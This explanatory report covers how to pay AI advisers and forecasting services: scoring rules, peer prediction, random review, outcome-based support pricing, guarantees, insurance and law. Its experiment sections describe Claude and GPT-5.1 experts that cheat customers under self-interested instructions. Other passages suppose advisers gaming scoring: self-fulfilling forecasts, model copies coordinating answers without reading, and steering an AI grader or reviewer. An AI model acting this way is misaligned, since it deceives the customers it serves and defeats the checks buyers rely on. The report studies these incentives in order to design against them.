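The seller may have its own interest in the buyer's choice. If the slow route's operator pays the forecasting company a $300 commission, the shares are far too small to keep the company honest. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), Boutilier designed payments that compensate an expert when the buyer chooses an option the expert likes less. The importer would therefore pay the forecasting company $300 whenever it used the express route. To do this, the importer would have to know about the commission, and it would probably rather hire a company that takes none.

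### Forecasts that change the event

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes forecasts that directly influence the events they predict. For example, inflation forecasts change what consumers do, and crime forecasts change where the police go. Strictly proper scoring rules pay more on average when the outcome is closer to certain, so they reward a forecaster for making predictions that push the outcome toward certainty.

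Suppose many lenders follow one AI adviser's estimate of the chance that a supplier will go bankrupt. If the estimate is 5%, they keep lending and the chance is 5%. If it is 40%, some withdraw and the chance is 40%. If it is 95%, they all withdraw and the chance is 95%. All three forecasts are accurate, but the quadratic rule pays 76 cents on average for the middle one and 95 cents for either extreme, so the adviser has no reason to prefer the forecast that keeps the supplier funded to the one that probably bankrupts it.

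Other forecasts become wrong because people act on them. Suppose the importer pays for priority unloading whenever the forecast chance of delay is above 40%, and this cuts the chance from 60% to 10%. No single forecast can then be right, because any forecast above 40% lowers the chance to 10%, and any other forecast leaves it at 60%. A forecaster who can state only whole percentages earns most by saying 41%, the lowest figure that makes the importer act. The importer should ask for two forecasts, one with priority unloading and one without. It then faces a choice between two options, which it can handle with shares or a random draw.

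*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) describes Hudson's remedy, which is to make forecasters compete so that one's gain is another's loss. Suppose two equally informed forecasters are each paid their own score minus the other's. Making the event more predictable raises both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains by doing it. Their payments average zero, so the buyer has to add a fixed fee.

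### Paying advisers for agreeing

When nobody will learn the truth in time, the buyer can compare several advisers' answers. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a method for this, now known as peer prediction, in 2005. The buyer pairs each adviser with another, treats the first one's answer as a forecast of the second one's, and uses a proper scoring rule to set the payment.

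Suppose half of an importer's supply contracts contain a serious legal risk. A careful AI adviser, which spends $20 on reading a contract, classifies it correctly 80% of the time, while one that guesses is right half the time. Two careful advisers whose mistakes are independent agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The buyer therefore scores an answer of "risky" from one adviser as a 68% forecast that the other will also answer "risky". Under the quadratic rule with a $1 unit, a careful adviser earns an average of 78 cents for reporting what it found and 65 cents for reporting the opposite.

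*Monitoring experts* (Azrieli, 2021) found that in a model of this kind, the cheapest payment scheme pays the experts only when they all give the same answer. In the example, reading the contract raises the chance of agreement from 50% to 68%, so the payment has to be at least $20 ÷ 0.18, or about $111. The US National Science Foundation tried something similar in 2013, when applicants to one programme reviewed each other's proposals and an applicant's own ranking improved if their reviews matched the overall ranking.

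A serious weakness of the method is that two advisers who always answer "safe" agree every time and collect the full $111 without reading anything. Neither can gain by changing its answers alone, so this is also an equilibrium, and it pays more than honest work. Azrieli thinks that experts who cannot communicate may struggle to coordinate on one answer when neither stands out, but one usually does. If only 10% of contracts are risky, always answering "safe" matches a careful adviser 74% of the time, while reading the contracts produces a match only 68% of the time. To make reading worthwhile, the buyer then has to pay more for agreement on the rare answer. The cheapest payments that work are about $160 for agreeing on "safe" and $457 for agreeing on "risky", which raises the average cost per adviser from $76 to $139.

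When advisers answer many questions, a buyer can avoid paying them for giving the same answer every time. Under a rule that Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed in 2013, the buyer pays advisers when their answers agree on the same contract and deducts money when their answers agree on different contracts. Advisers who always answer "safe" agree equally often on both, so they earn nothing.

### Why copies of one model are poor witnesses

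Peer prediction needs advisers who form their judgments independently. When two independent advisers with 80% accuracy agree, they are right 94% of the time. Two copies of one AI model may misread a clause in the same way. If they always make the same mistakes, they are right only 80% of the time when they agree, even with a hundred more copies.

Copies can also coordinate without communicating, because each can predict the others' likely answers. They might call every long contract risky without reading it. Dasgupta and Ghosh's remedy does not detect this, because the answers vary from contract to contract. If half the contracts are long, the copies agree on every contract but on only half of the mismatched pairs, a difference of 50 percentage points. For careful, independent advisers, the difference is only 18 points. The same problem arises with companies that resell one model.

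A buyer who can find only two independent systems may not lose much. Azrieli shows that a given amount of accuracy is more useful when fewer experts share it. Two experts who are each right three-quarters of the time are more useful than three who are each right two-thirds of the time. A pair in which one is right seven-eighths of the time and the other five-eighths is better still.

Researchers have extended peer prediction from simple answers to written text, but Della Penna warns that even with a good scoring method, an adviser can influence the text or judgement its advice is scored against. This is a particular risk when the grader is an AI model that has read the advice. The advice should inform the buyer's decision without influencing the grade that determines the adviser's pay.

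In Della Penna's model, an adviser still does best by being honest if the average gain from honest advice is greater than D + 2Lε. D is the adviser's outside interest in the decision, L is the most that the grade can change its pay, and ε is how far its own report can shift the probability of a grade. Suppose an adviser earns $30 more on average by being honest, its outside interest is worth $10, and a good grade is worth $100. If its wording can shift the chance of a good grade by 5 percentage points, the threshold is $20, which is less than the $30 gain. If its wording can shift the chance by 20 points, the threshold is $50, and the gain is too small. Doubling the pay in this second case would raise the gain to $60 but the threshold to $90. Higher pay can therefore outweigh an outside interest such as a commission, but it can't make up for too much influence over the grade, because the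 effect of that influence grows with the pay.

### Checking a random sample

The buyer can instead pay a human expert to review some of the answers. Suppose a lawyer charges $500 to review a contract and always reaches the right conclusion. After the AI adviser has answered, the buyer samples one in ten answers for the lawyer to review, and pays the adviser only for those the lawyer finds correct. If reading a contract costs the adviser $20 and raises its chance of being right by 30 percentage points, the payment for each of those answers has to be at least $20 ÷ (0.1 × 0.3), or about $667, to make reading worthwhile.

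| Method | Payment for a success | Average cost per contract, including reviews |
|---|---|---|
| The truth is visible | $67 | $53 |
| Two advisers paid for agreeing | $111 each | $151 |
| One adviser, lawyer checks 1 in 10 | $667 | $103 |
| One adviser, lawyer checks 1 in 100 | $6,667 | $58 |

Random review is cheaper than peer prediction here if the lawyer checks fewer than about one contract in five. It also works when every AI system makes the same mistake, and the advisers gain nothing by coordinating their answers. Very rare reviews have the same drawbacks as the random checks described earlier, though a public random draw would at least stop the importer from secretly skipping reviews. Lawyers also make mistakes, and an AI adviser with information about its reviewer's habits may tailor its advice to the reviewer's preferences.

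None of these payments keeps out an adviser that guesses. A guesser paired with a careful adviser still earns $56 per contract on average, as much as the careful adviser keeps after paying for its reading. To keep guessers out, the importer would also have to charge advisers a fee or require a deposit from them.

If the outcome will eventually be known, the buyer can hold back part of the payment until then. For a forecast about 2035, the buyer could also pay sooner, based on a later forecast by a better-informed adviser, though this brings back the problem of advisers making the same mistakes.

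### Experiments with services nobody can judge

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) tested AI experts in a market for credence goods, using a game that Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter had run with people. Four experts compete for four customers. Each customer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only the experts can tell which. A thorough treatment costs the expert 6 and solves either problem, while a cheap one costs 2 and solves only the small one. A solution is worth 10 to the customer, and a customer who hires nobody receives 1.6.

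Each expert posts a price for each treatment. With no rules, an expert can give the cheap treatment and charge for the thorough one. Under verifiability, the expert must charge for the treatment it gave, but may give the wrong one. Under liability, the expert must solve the problem, but may still overcharge.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, played the AI experts. The table shows total income, as a share of the maximum possible, when the model was told to maximise the expert's income.

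| Rule | People on both sides | Claude as expert, people as customers | Claude on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 37% | 27% |
| Verifiability | 65% | 39% | 27% |
| Liability | 84% | 84% | 100% |

When Claude played both sides without liability, no customer hired an expert, and the customers received 27% for staying out. Human customers were more trusting, but with no rules only 44–50% hired a Claude expert, compared with 66% who hired a human expert. Their caution made sense, because without liability Claude always gave the cheap treatment, whereas about 70% of human experts intended to treat all four customers honestly. Experts still earned more with Claude acting for them than human experts earned on their own, so they have a reason to use it.

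In theory, verifiability is enough to keep an expert honest if the expert earns the same margin on both treatments, for example with prices of 3 and 7, because cheating then gains it nothing. An AI company could price short and long analyses this way. Human customers seemed to trust such prices. After seeing data from human markets, Claude charged 4 and 8, and people hired it as often as they hired human experts. Claude still gave every customer the cheap treatment, though it earned nothing extra by doing so, which shows that equal margins don't guarantee that a seller will act in the customer's interest.

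### What the model is told to want

Erlei then let human experts hand their decisions to Claude and choose its objective, and most did. The most popular objectives were maximising the expert's own income and maximising the combined income of expert and customer. About 20% chose fairness.

With no rules, telling customers which objective each expert had chosen raised the share who hired an expert from 66% to 80%, and total income from 52% to 74% of the maximum. Customers moved away from selfish models, whose share fell from 53% to 11%, while the share choosing models that maximised combined income rose from 20% to 58%. When every model was selfish, disclosure reduced hiring from 70% to 56%. Under liability, disclosure made no significant difference to total income.

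The experts did not know that customers might see their choice. Some may have been less selfish than their choice would have made them seem, and others might have chosen differently had they known. Customers could rely on the disclosure because the researchers guaranteed it, but a real company could publish a generous objective and give the model a selfish one. With no rules, experts earned most when the model was selfish and customers did not know it. A buyer would therefore need evidence of the model's actual instructions, perhaps from an auditor or attested hardware.

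In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) repeated the game with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 playing both customers and experts. They ran 50 single-round markets for each of 12 combinations of rule and objective, plus markets of 16 rounds. In single rounds with no rules, customers hired only experts that maximised combined income, and those experts charged so little that they lost money. Under liability, every customer hired an expert.

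Over 16 rounds, prices fell and most customers took part, but selfish experts kept cheating. The table covers markets with no rules and no way to recognise an expert from one round to the next. Efficiency here is 0% when everyone stays out and 100% when income is at its maximum, so these figures can't be compared with those in the previous table.

| Experts | Big problems given the cheap treatment | Efficiency | Expert's income per round |
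|---|---|---|---|
| People, in the 2011 experiment | 73% | 13% | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.1, no stated objective | almost 100% | 47% | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.1, own income | 100% | 50% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 89% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.1, combined income | 6% | 87% | −0.8 |

A one-sentence instruction changed the experts' honesty far more than any market rule except liability. Erlei and Meub left liability out of the longer markets. Verifiability cut efficiency to 9% for experts with no stated objective, but it let the fair experts and those maximising combined income earn small profits, which makes their behaviour easier to sustain.

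Letting customers recognise experts also had mixed effects. It raised customers' total income from $103 to $184 when experts had no stated objective, but cut it from $160 to $55 when experts were selfish, less than the $102 customers would have made by staying out of the market. GPT-5.1 customers looked mainly at prices and kept returning to cheap experts who cheated them, so an AI purchasing agent may not punish bad service.

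The people in the 2011 experiment cheated far more than those in Erlei's, so the comparison between AI and human honesty depends heavily on the setting. Both studies also used models that newer ones have since surpassed. Because both gave every expert a free and perfect diagnosis, they test honesty but not skill. Liability worked well partly because the game enforced it automatically, whereas a customer who never discovers that legal advice was bad cannot sue over it.

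### Which payment fits which case

| What the buyer can observe | Payment that fits | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Only the result of the option it chose | A share of the result, or scores with some random choices | The seller must bear losses, or the buyer must sometimes choose badly |
| A result that the forecast affects | Separate forecasts for each response, paid for in the same way | The buyer has to list its possible responses in advance |
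| No result, but an expert can judge the advice | Payment after random expert review | Rare, large payments and mistaken reviewers |
| No result, but independent advisers exist | Payment for agreement, minus agreement by chance | Systems that share a model |
| Nothing, even later | A fixed fee with equal margins, plus liability and disclosed instructions | Someone has to detect the failures and check the instructions |

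One company may sell an importer several of these kinds of advice, such as delay forecasts, route recommendations and contract reviews. A single monthly fee would not reward the company for doing any of them carefully. The importer could instead score the delay forecasts, give the company a share of the savings from better routes, and have a lawyer check a few of the contract reviews.

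## How are AI advisers priced and guaranteed in practice?

Few AI companies offer contracts divided up this carefully. Most charge for access or use, so the buyer pays the same for good advice as for bad. The main exception is customer support, where businesses often pay for an AI agent only when it resolves a customer's question.

### Who pays for bad advice

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relations, lets businesses pay for its Agentforce AI agents per employee, per action or per conversation, according to Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*. Since July 2026, businesses can also pay $2 for each inquiry resolved by Help Agent, a ready-made product.

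| Price unit | Example | What the buyer pays if the advice is bad | How the seller can profit at the buyer's expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $125 per employee per month | Full price | Use a cheaper model |
| Tokens | A developer's rate per million tokens | Full price | Write longer answers |
| Task | 10 cents per action, or $2 per conversation | Full price | Take needless actions, or spend little on each conversation |
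| Result | $2 per resolved inquiry | Nothing, if someone notices | Count failures as successes |

The first three give the seller no direct reason to be right. They rely on the threat of lost future business, which is weak when customers are slow to notice poor advice. Paying by result adds a direct reason, but the buyer still bears any harm the advice does. If a support agent wrongly promises someone a $500 refund, the seller loses at most its $2 fee and the cost of running the model, and it still collects the fee if that person leaves happy.

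Buyers also pay to pass the risk of failure to the seller. Salesforce's *Flex Credits Rate Card* (2026) prices a Help Agent resolution at 400 credits ($2) and an ordinary action at 20 credits (10 cents). A question that takes four actions therefore costs 40 cents when billed by the action, before any charges for data. Even if only 70% of attempts succeed, each success costs about 57 cents. A business that can build and test its own agent may find $2 per resolution expensive.

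Deloitte's *Accounting for Outcome-Based Pricing in an Agentic AI Software Product* describes other arrangements. In one, the buyer pays a fixed fee, gets some of it back if performance falls below a threshold, and pays extra if performance is above target. This resembles the fulcrum fee, except that the seller never owes more than it was paid. In another, the buyer prepays for a number of successes and may lose any it has not used, which shifts part of the risk back to the buyer. If a business pays $2,000 for 1,000 resolutions and the agent completes only 600 before the rest expire, each one costs $3.33 instead of $2. Mansfield, of the negotiation consultancy UpperEdge, reports that Salesforce's prepaid packs start at 1,000 resolutions.

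### What counts as a resolved question

Prices have fallen as sellers have moved to charging by result. In April 2026 HubSpot, another maker of customer software, changed the price of its AI agent from $1 per conversation to 50 cents per resolved conversation. HubSpot reports that the agent resolves 65% of conversations. At that rate, the average price per conversation would fall from $1 to about 33 cents.

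But the companies define "resolved" differently. Sher sets out Intercom's terms in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. Intercom now calls itself Fin, after its AI agent. Salesforce agreed in June to buy the company for about $3.6 billion (Salesforce, 2026), and Dina (2026) reported in September, in *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal*, that the purchase had closed. Zendesk defines a resolution in its help pages, and HubSpot does so in *Understand the customer agent*. Prasad Raje, a Salesforce executive, gave Martin that company's formal definition. The Zendesk prices below come from TechTarget's *Outcome-based AI pricing hits a measurement problem*.

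| Company | Price per resolution | If the customer goes silent after an answer | What prevents the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom (Fin) | $0.99 | Resolved | A request for more help, even if the customer comes back to the conversation later |
| Zendesk | $1.50 with a commitment, $2.00 without | After 72 hours, a language model reads the conversation and decides | A request for more help, or rejection by the model |
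| HubSpot | $0.50 | Resolved after 72 hours, if the agent shared a source or took an action | The customer's request for a human within the 72 hours |
| Salesforce | $2.00 | Resolved after two hours in chat or ten minutes by phone, if there were at least two turns of messages | Negative final feedback, or a transfer to a human without positive feedback |

A customer's silence is poor evidence that an AI agent has helped them. The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice* gives the example of a shopper who gives up on a furniture retailer's AI agent and buys from a competitor, leaving as silently as a satisfied shopper would. Sher confirms that Intercom charges when a frustrated customer leaves, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a human. Raje told Martin that Salesforce cannot tell why a customer closes a tab.

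Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 questions. If half of the other 40 customers leave without complaining, the seller charges for 80 resolutions. At 99 cents each, the buyer pays $1.32 for every question solved. If the seller then makes it harder to reach a human, so that 30 of the 40 leave without complaining, it can charge for 90 resolutions without solving any more questions.

Zendesk's language-model check should remove some of these charges. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* describes a similar check that also requires a complete answer. Both checks resemble the random expert reviews discussed earlier, but they cover every silent conversation and the seller supplies the reviewer. A model that reads only the conversation can reject an irrelevant answer, but it may well accept a confident wrong answer that the customer believed.

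Under HubSpot's terms, negative feedback after the 72 hours does not cancel a charge. If an emailed answer turns out to be wrong and the customer writes back on the fourth day, HubSpot can charge the business for both answers. Intercom would cancel the first charge in that case. But Intercom can charge even when a customer has asked for a human, if Fin is set up to collect details first and the customer never supplies them.

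Intercom's prices for sales inquiries give it a reason to favour approving prospects. It charges $9.99 when its agent, Fin, classifies a prospect as meeting the buyer's criteria and 99 cents when Fin classifies the prospect as falling short. If 20 of 100 prospects meet the criteria, Intercom earns $279 if Fin answers honestly and $999 if Fin approves everyone. HubSpot's customer agent avoids this problem because HubSpot charges the same however the agent classifies a lead. HubSpot's prospecting agent still has the problem, because HubSpot charges $1 for each lead the agent recommends, even if the lead never buys anything.

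### Disputes over the bill

In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a post on Intercom's forum, a customer complained that Fin had been credited with resolving 16 of 40 tickets but had not solved 9 of those 16. That would lower its resolution rate from 40% to 17.5%. At 99 cents per credited resolution, the customer would have paid $2.26 for each ticket Fin solved. One customer's 16 tickets are weak evidence about Fin in general, but the customer blamed a rule that is still in Intercom's terms. Under that rule, a conversation can count as resolved by Fin even if an employee steps in after Fin has answered. Before Zendesk changed its rules in 2026, a customer complained on Zendesk's help site that a message saying the business was closed had counted as an automated resolution.

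Raje told Martin that in a dispute, Salesforce can supply session counts and full transcripts. These would show whether Salesforce had applied its rules correctly, but it could apply them correctly without customers getting the help they needed. Craig Durr, an analyst quoted by TechTarget, notes that the party that chooses the measure also sends the invoice. Numerai's tournament has the opposite problem, because the buyer scores the results. Mansfield advises buyers to include in the order examples of what counts, reports for checking the bill, and a remedy for disputed results.

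Resolution rates are as hard to compare as prices. In May, Zendesk (2026) changed its published rate to include conversations that ended quietly but failed the language model's check, although it does not charge for them. If 45 of 100 conversations pass the check and another 15 end quietly but fail it, the reported rate rises from 45% to 60% with no change in the service.

### Why support comes first

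The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had begun offering to charge some major customers only when its AI succeeds at tasks such as handling support requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works* adds that OpenAI has not announced the offer and the terms and prices are unknown. It also describes such pricing as the norm in customer support for the past year. Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing* reports that Oracle and Pegasystems also have result-based offers.

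It has not replaced older pricing even there. Zendesk's *Pricing for the #1 AI customer service solution* still describes the company's prices as based mainly on the number of support staff, with its main plans priced at $19 to $115 a month per staff member. A business can therefore pay for each staff member as well as for each question the AI resolves.

This pricing suits customer support because businesses receive many similar questions and usually find out quickly if an answer failed. Someone who still can't log in after a password reset will probably write again the same day. With thousands of questions a month, luck largely averages out, and no single fee matters much to the buyer or the seller.

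Counting 72 hours of silence as success would not work for a delay forecast, because the forecasting company would collect its fee while the ship was still at sea. Silence would be even weaker evidence of success for a legal opinion.

Payment is also all or nothing. Durr describes an AI that checks a customer's identity, finds the order and leaves an employee with two minutes of work instead of fifteen. The seller earns nothing for this, so it has a reason to keep a conversation that it should hand to an employee.

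A seller with a lower price per result can cost the buyer more overall. Durr argues that a seller charging $2 per resolved question and resolving 70% of a business's questions is better than one charging 50 cents and resolving 30%. If employees handle the rest at $6 a question, 100 questions cost $320 with the first seller and $435 with the second. The first is cheaper whenever an employee's answer costs more than about $3.13. Durr therefore advises buyers to ask what share of their questions the seller will commit to resolving.

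A fee for each resolution has the same weakness as any no-result, no-fee contract, which is that a seller with a cheap, poor model can offer the same terms as a seller with a good one. Frequent results help a business notice a poor model and leave, but only if the business itself checks the conversations in which the customer stopped replying.

### Money-back and performance guarantees

Some sellers also risk fees they have already collected. Intercom's *Fin Guarantee* refunds what a new customer has spent on Fin, up to $1 million, if the customer is dissatisfied and asks within 90 days. The customer must have used Fin on at least 250 paid conversations. Nobody has to prove that the answers were bad, which avoids disputes but also lets a satisfied customer claim a refund. For the seller, the refund works like a no-result, no-fee contract settled once, at the end of the trial, so a seller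 of poor advice loses only what it spent running the service.

Fin has a second programme, closer to a real deposit, which promises to pay $1 million if a customer with more than 250,000 conversations a month does not reach a resolution rate of 65%. At 99 cents per resolution and a 65% rate, a customer with 250,000 conversations would pay about $161,000 a month, so the penalty equals roughly six months of fees. However, if the rate follows Intercom's billing definition, users who give up without saying so count towards the 65%.

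Fini, a smaller vendor, lets large new customers cancel and owe nothing for the first 90 days if the agent misses its targets, which include resolving 90% of eligible questions. Its terms require at least 100,000 AI-handled interactions so that the results are statistically valid. But 1,000 interactions would measure a 90% rate to within about two percentage points, so the requirement does more to limit who can claim than to improve the measurement.

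These promises depend on which questions count as "eligible". Richpanel's *Trust · Guarantee* excludes spam, outages at other companies, languages the agent was not set up for and requests outside its agreed tasks. Each exclusion is reasonable, since a seller should not pay for failures it could not prevent. But an agent that solves 50 of 100 questions has a success rate of 67% if 25 of its failures are excluded, so whoever classifies the questions can decide whether the seller pays.

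### Insurance for AI performance

An insurer can back a guarantee that the seller might be unable to honor. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has offered such insurance since 2018 under the name aiSure. The AI company guarantees its customers a certain level of performance, and if the system falls short, Munich Re covers what the company owes them. Munich Re assesses the system before agreeing to insure it.

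Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025 that covers legal claims caused by underperforming AI. The policy pays out only if the system has become worse than it was when Armilla assessed it, for example by giving correct answers 85% of the time instead of 95%, so one wrong answer is not enough. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also launched in 2025, combines insurance with audits against its own standard for AI agents.

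A trigger based on deterioration helps protect the buyer against model substitution, but not against a system that was poor from the start and stays that way. To assess that second risk, the buyer can look at the insurer's price. In the earlier deposit example, a skilled company failed 10% of the time and an unskilled one 40%. An insurer that could tell them apart would need to charge at least $10,000 to cover a $100,000 payment by the skilled company and at least $40,000 for the unskilled one. The insurer has its own money at stake, so its quote is better evidence than the seller's advertisement.

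Unlike a seller that posts a deposit, an insured seller that pays a fixed premium loses little when its advice fails, unless it bears part of each loss or pays more after a claim. And when many companies use the same AI model, one flaw could produce claims from all of them at once.

The seller's ordinary business insurance may not cover losses from AI-generated advice. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

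### Fees and claims that the law restricts

American law limits payment by result for investment advice. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 generally forbids registered advisers from taking a share of a client's gains, because Congress feared that such fees would encourage speculation. Wealthy clients are exempt from this rule. The thresholds set in 2021 were at least $1.1 million under the adviser's management or a net worth above $2.2 million, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adjusts them for inflation every five years. Mutual funds may charge performance fees only in the fulcrum form.

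The law therefore protects most small investors from the free option described earlier. It doesn't screen out unskilled advisers, who can still charge a percentage of the money they manage. It also exempts publishers. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that the author of a genuine newsletter giving everyone the same advice was not an investment adviser under the Act. The seller of an AI system that tailors its answers to each customer's finances would find it harder to claim that exemption. Forecasts of late shipments are not investment advice, so the importer and its forecaster can agree on any fee.

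Since November 2022, registered advisers have also had to follow stricter SEC rules on advertised performance. They must show returns after fees wherever they show returns before fees, and may advertise back tests only to audiences for whom they are relevant. In the first case under the rule, in 2023, the SEC penalised Titan Global Capital Management for advertising an annualised return of 2,700% on a cryptocurrency strategy. Titan had assumed that three weeks of hypothetical results would continue for a year, and a gain of about 21% every three weeks compounds to roughly that figure. These rules partly serve the same purpose as a public register of forecasts, but they don't require an adviser to reveal how many strategies it tried and dropped.

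False claims about AI can also bring penalties. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had misrepresented their use of AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, has challenged claims about how well AI works. DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 after the FTC alleged that it had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate, although independent tests on general text had found 53% accuracy.

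Guarantees can be false too. In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, a seller of AI phone agents, alleging among other things that it failed to honour its refund guarantees.

Fines for false claims resemble a forfeited deposit, except that the regulator must first discover the claim and prove it false. They are unlikely to deter a seller that expects to earn more than the fine, and they do not apply to a seller that makes no specific claims.

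The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes producers liable for defects without proof of fault. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and covers people's injuries, damage to their property and loss of their data, but not a company's lost profits. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. An importer that loses sales because of a bad forecast therefore still depends mainly on the promises in its contract.

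## What would a sound contract for an AI forecasting service look like?

Suppose a retailer wants to buy 600 forecasts a year from an AI company. Each one predicts whether a store will sell more than a certain amount of a product next week, and the retailer orders a large or small delivery accordingly. The right order gains it $100 and the wrong one loses it $100. Without a forecast, the retailer has a 50% chance of ordering correctly, so it expects to gain nothing. A skilled seller knows whether the chance of high demand is 70% or 30%. With that knowledge, the retailer orders correctly 70% of the time and gains an average of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = $40 per decision, or $24,000 a year.

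### What the retailer pays

The retailer pays the seller $400 × (0.25 − Brier score) per question, which is the quadratic rule with a 50% forecast as the baseline. It also charges the seller $4 per question to enter. Before that charge, a seller who forecasts 70% earns $64 if the event happens and loses $96 if it doesn't. These amounts are reversed for a 30% forecast.

| Seller | Average score payment | After the entry charge | Over 600 questions |
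|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | $16 | $12 | $7,200 |
| Always says 50% | $0 | −$4 | −$2,400 |
| Says 70% or 30% at random | −$16 | −$20 | −$12,000 |

The skilled seller makes a profit if its research costs less than $12 per question. The retailer keeps the other $28 of the $40, or $16,800 a year.

Buyers of wind power forecasts usually put much less of the fee at stake. IEA Wind's *Recommended Practice on Forecast Solution Selection* (2021), guidance from an international research programme, puts performance pay at 10–30% of the yearly contract. If the retailer paid $7,200 a year with 20% of it at stake, a seller with no skill would still collect $5,760. Such a contract encourages good forecasters to improve, but the buyer has to screen out bad ones before signing. IEA Wind suggests checking references and staff experience, and advises against relying on a trial alone.

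The payments also depend on each question being equally likely to turn out "yes" or "no". If 60% turn out "yes", a seller that knows nothing else can say 60% every time and earn back its entry charge. If 65% do, it can say 65% every time and make $5 per question. The retailer should therefore update the baseline regularly from its own sales. Ofgem's *Decisions on the ESO guidance documents for 2021-23* (2021) set a moving benchmark for Britain's wind forecasts, at 5% less than the average error over five years. The drawback of basing a benchmark on the seller's own errors is that forecasting well this year makes next year's target harder.

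### Why 20 questions are too few

The skilled seller's result on one question has a standard deviation of about $73. Over 600 questions, its expected profit before the entry charge is $9,600, with a standard deviation of about $1,800, so it is almost certain to make money. Over 20 questions, its expected profit before the charge is $320, with a standard deviation of about $328, and it loses money on 23% of contracts after paying the charge.

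A seller who guesses at random needs at least 13 right answers to come out ahead on such a contract, and has a 13% chance of getting them. With 600 questions, the seller would need 376 right answers, and the chance of that is less than one in a billion.

A seller who guesses comes out ahead only 13% of the time, but that is enough to profit if it can walk away from its losses. If the retailer settles everything at the end, including the entry charge, and the seller disappears when it owes money, guessing earns an average of $24 per 20-question contract. The seller could sign a hundred of these contracts under different names. If the retailer collects the $80 entry charge in advance, guessing loses an average of $45 per contract.

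Numerai lets people enter its tournament without a stake, but its fund uses only staked predictions, partly because random predictions sometimes score well by luck. In its forum post *Changing scoring payouts again to MMC only*, Numerai complained that participants could earn money while hurting its fund. It hoped a stricter payment rule would persuade people who did not believe in their own models to stop staking. The retailer's entry charge has the same purpose.

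### The deposit and the stopping rule

The entry charge deters sellers who know they are guessing. An overconfident seller will pay it anyway, so the retailer also needs a deposit and a limit on losses. If the contract ends once the seller's total losses, including entry charges, reach $1,000, a random guesser will reach that limit after about 50 questions, and a seller who always says 50% will reach it after 250. A skilled seller has less than a 2% chance of ever reaching it.

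The deposit has to cover this $1,000 plus the possible losses on forecasts still waiting for a result. If 12 are open at a time and each can lose $100, the deposit is $2,200. A third party should hold it. At a 5% cost of capital, tying up that money costs the seller $110 a year. These figures assume that the contract accepts only forecasts between 30% and 70%. A wrong forecast of 90% would cost the seller $228, including the entry charge, so a wider range would need a larger deposit or smaller payments.

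Judging the seller on each month separately would work badly. With 50 questions a month, a skilled seller has a 14% chance of losing money in any one month. If a single losing month ended the contract, the retailer would dismiss a skilled seller within a year 84% of the time.

Britain's energy regulator made a mistake of this kind when it designed payments for National Grid, which ran the electricity system. The regulator wanted demand forecasts that were as likely to be too high as too low. In winter, National Grid forecast demand at ten points of the day. Under the first proposal, it would pay the maximum monthly penalty of £42,000 if at least 70% of the month's forecasts for any one of those points erred in the same direction. The Smith Institute, which advised National Grid, calculated that an unbiased forecaster had more than a 35% chance of paying the maximum in a winter month.

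Ofgem's *Final proposals for electricity System Operator incentives from April 2017* (2017) required two points to fail, instead of one, before the maximum penalty applied. This cut the monthly chance of a maximum penalty to less than 7% in winter and 10% in summer, but the Smith Institute still put the chance of at least one in a year at 62%. For wind forecasts, which covered 48 half-hours a day, the monthly chance fell only from 87% to 61%.

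Road agencies have tried simpler rules. As part of an evaluation of Virginia's road weather stations and forecasts, Roosevelt and Hanson (1997) surveyed other states and Canadian provinces. Fifteen agencies bought weather forecasts for their roadside stations, but only New Hampshire required the forecasts to be accurate. Its draft contract let the state leave after a year if fewer than 80% of snow and ice forecasts were right, or if the average error in timing exceeded one hour.

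If there were 20 such forecasts in a winter, a forecaster with a true success rate of 85% would have a 17% chance of missing the 80% mark, while one with a true rate of 75% would have a 41% chance of reaching it. The rule is therefore reasonable if it only allows the state to end the contract, but it would be unreliable if it ended the contract automatically. IEA Wind also prefers payments that change gradually with performance to pass-or-fail payments, because gradual payments still give a forecaster who expects to miss a target a reason to improve.

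### Registering forecasts in advance

The contract should list all the questions before the seller sees any of them, so that it cannot pick the easy ones. The seller sends each forecast to a third party before the retailer places its order, and the third party records the time. A missing forecast counts as 50%, so it costs the seller $4. The contract also has to name the sales records that will settle each question.

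Without such records, nobody can tell later whether the service was any good. Virginia paid $9,600 a month for road forecasts under a contract that didn't require them to be accurate or on time. When Roosevelt and Hanson tried to check the forecasts, so few had survived that they could check only 170 cases at two stations. Precipitation fell in freezing conditions in 16 of those cases, and the forecasts predicted only eight of them.

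There were still no standard terms for buying forecasts in late 2025. *Materials and Guidance to Maximize the Value of a Weather Services Contract* (2025), a request from Minnesota's transport department, sought someone to write a contract template for state agencies. Its sample questions cover which forecasts an agency needs and how it should receive them, but not paying for accuracy.

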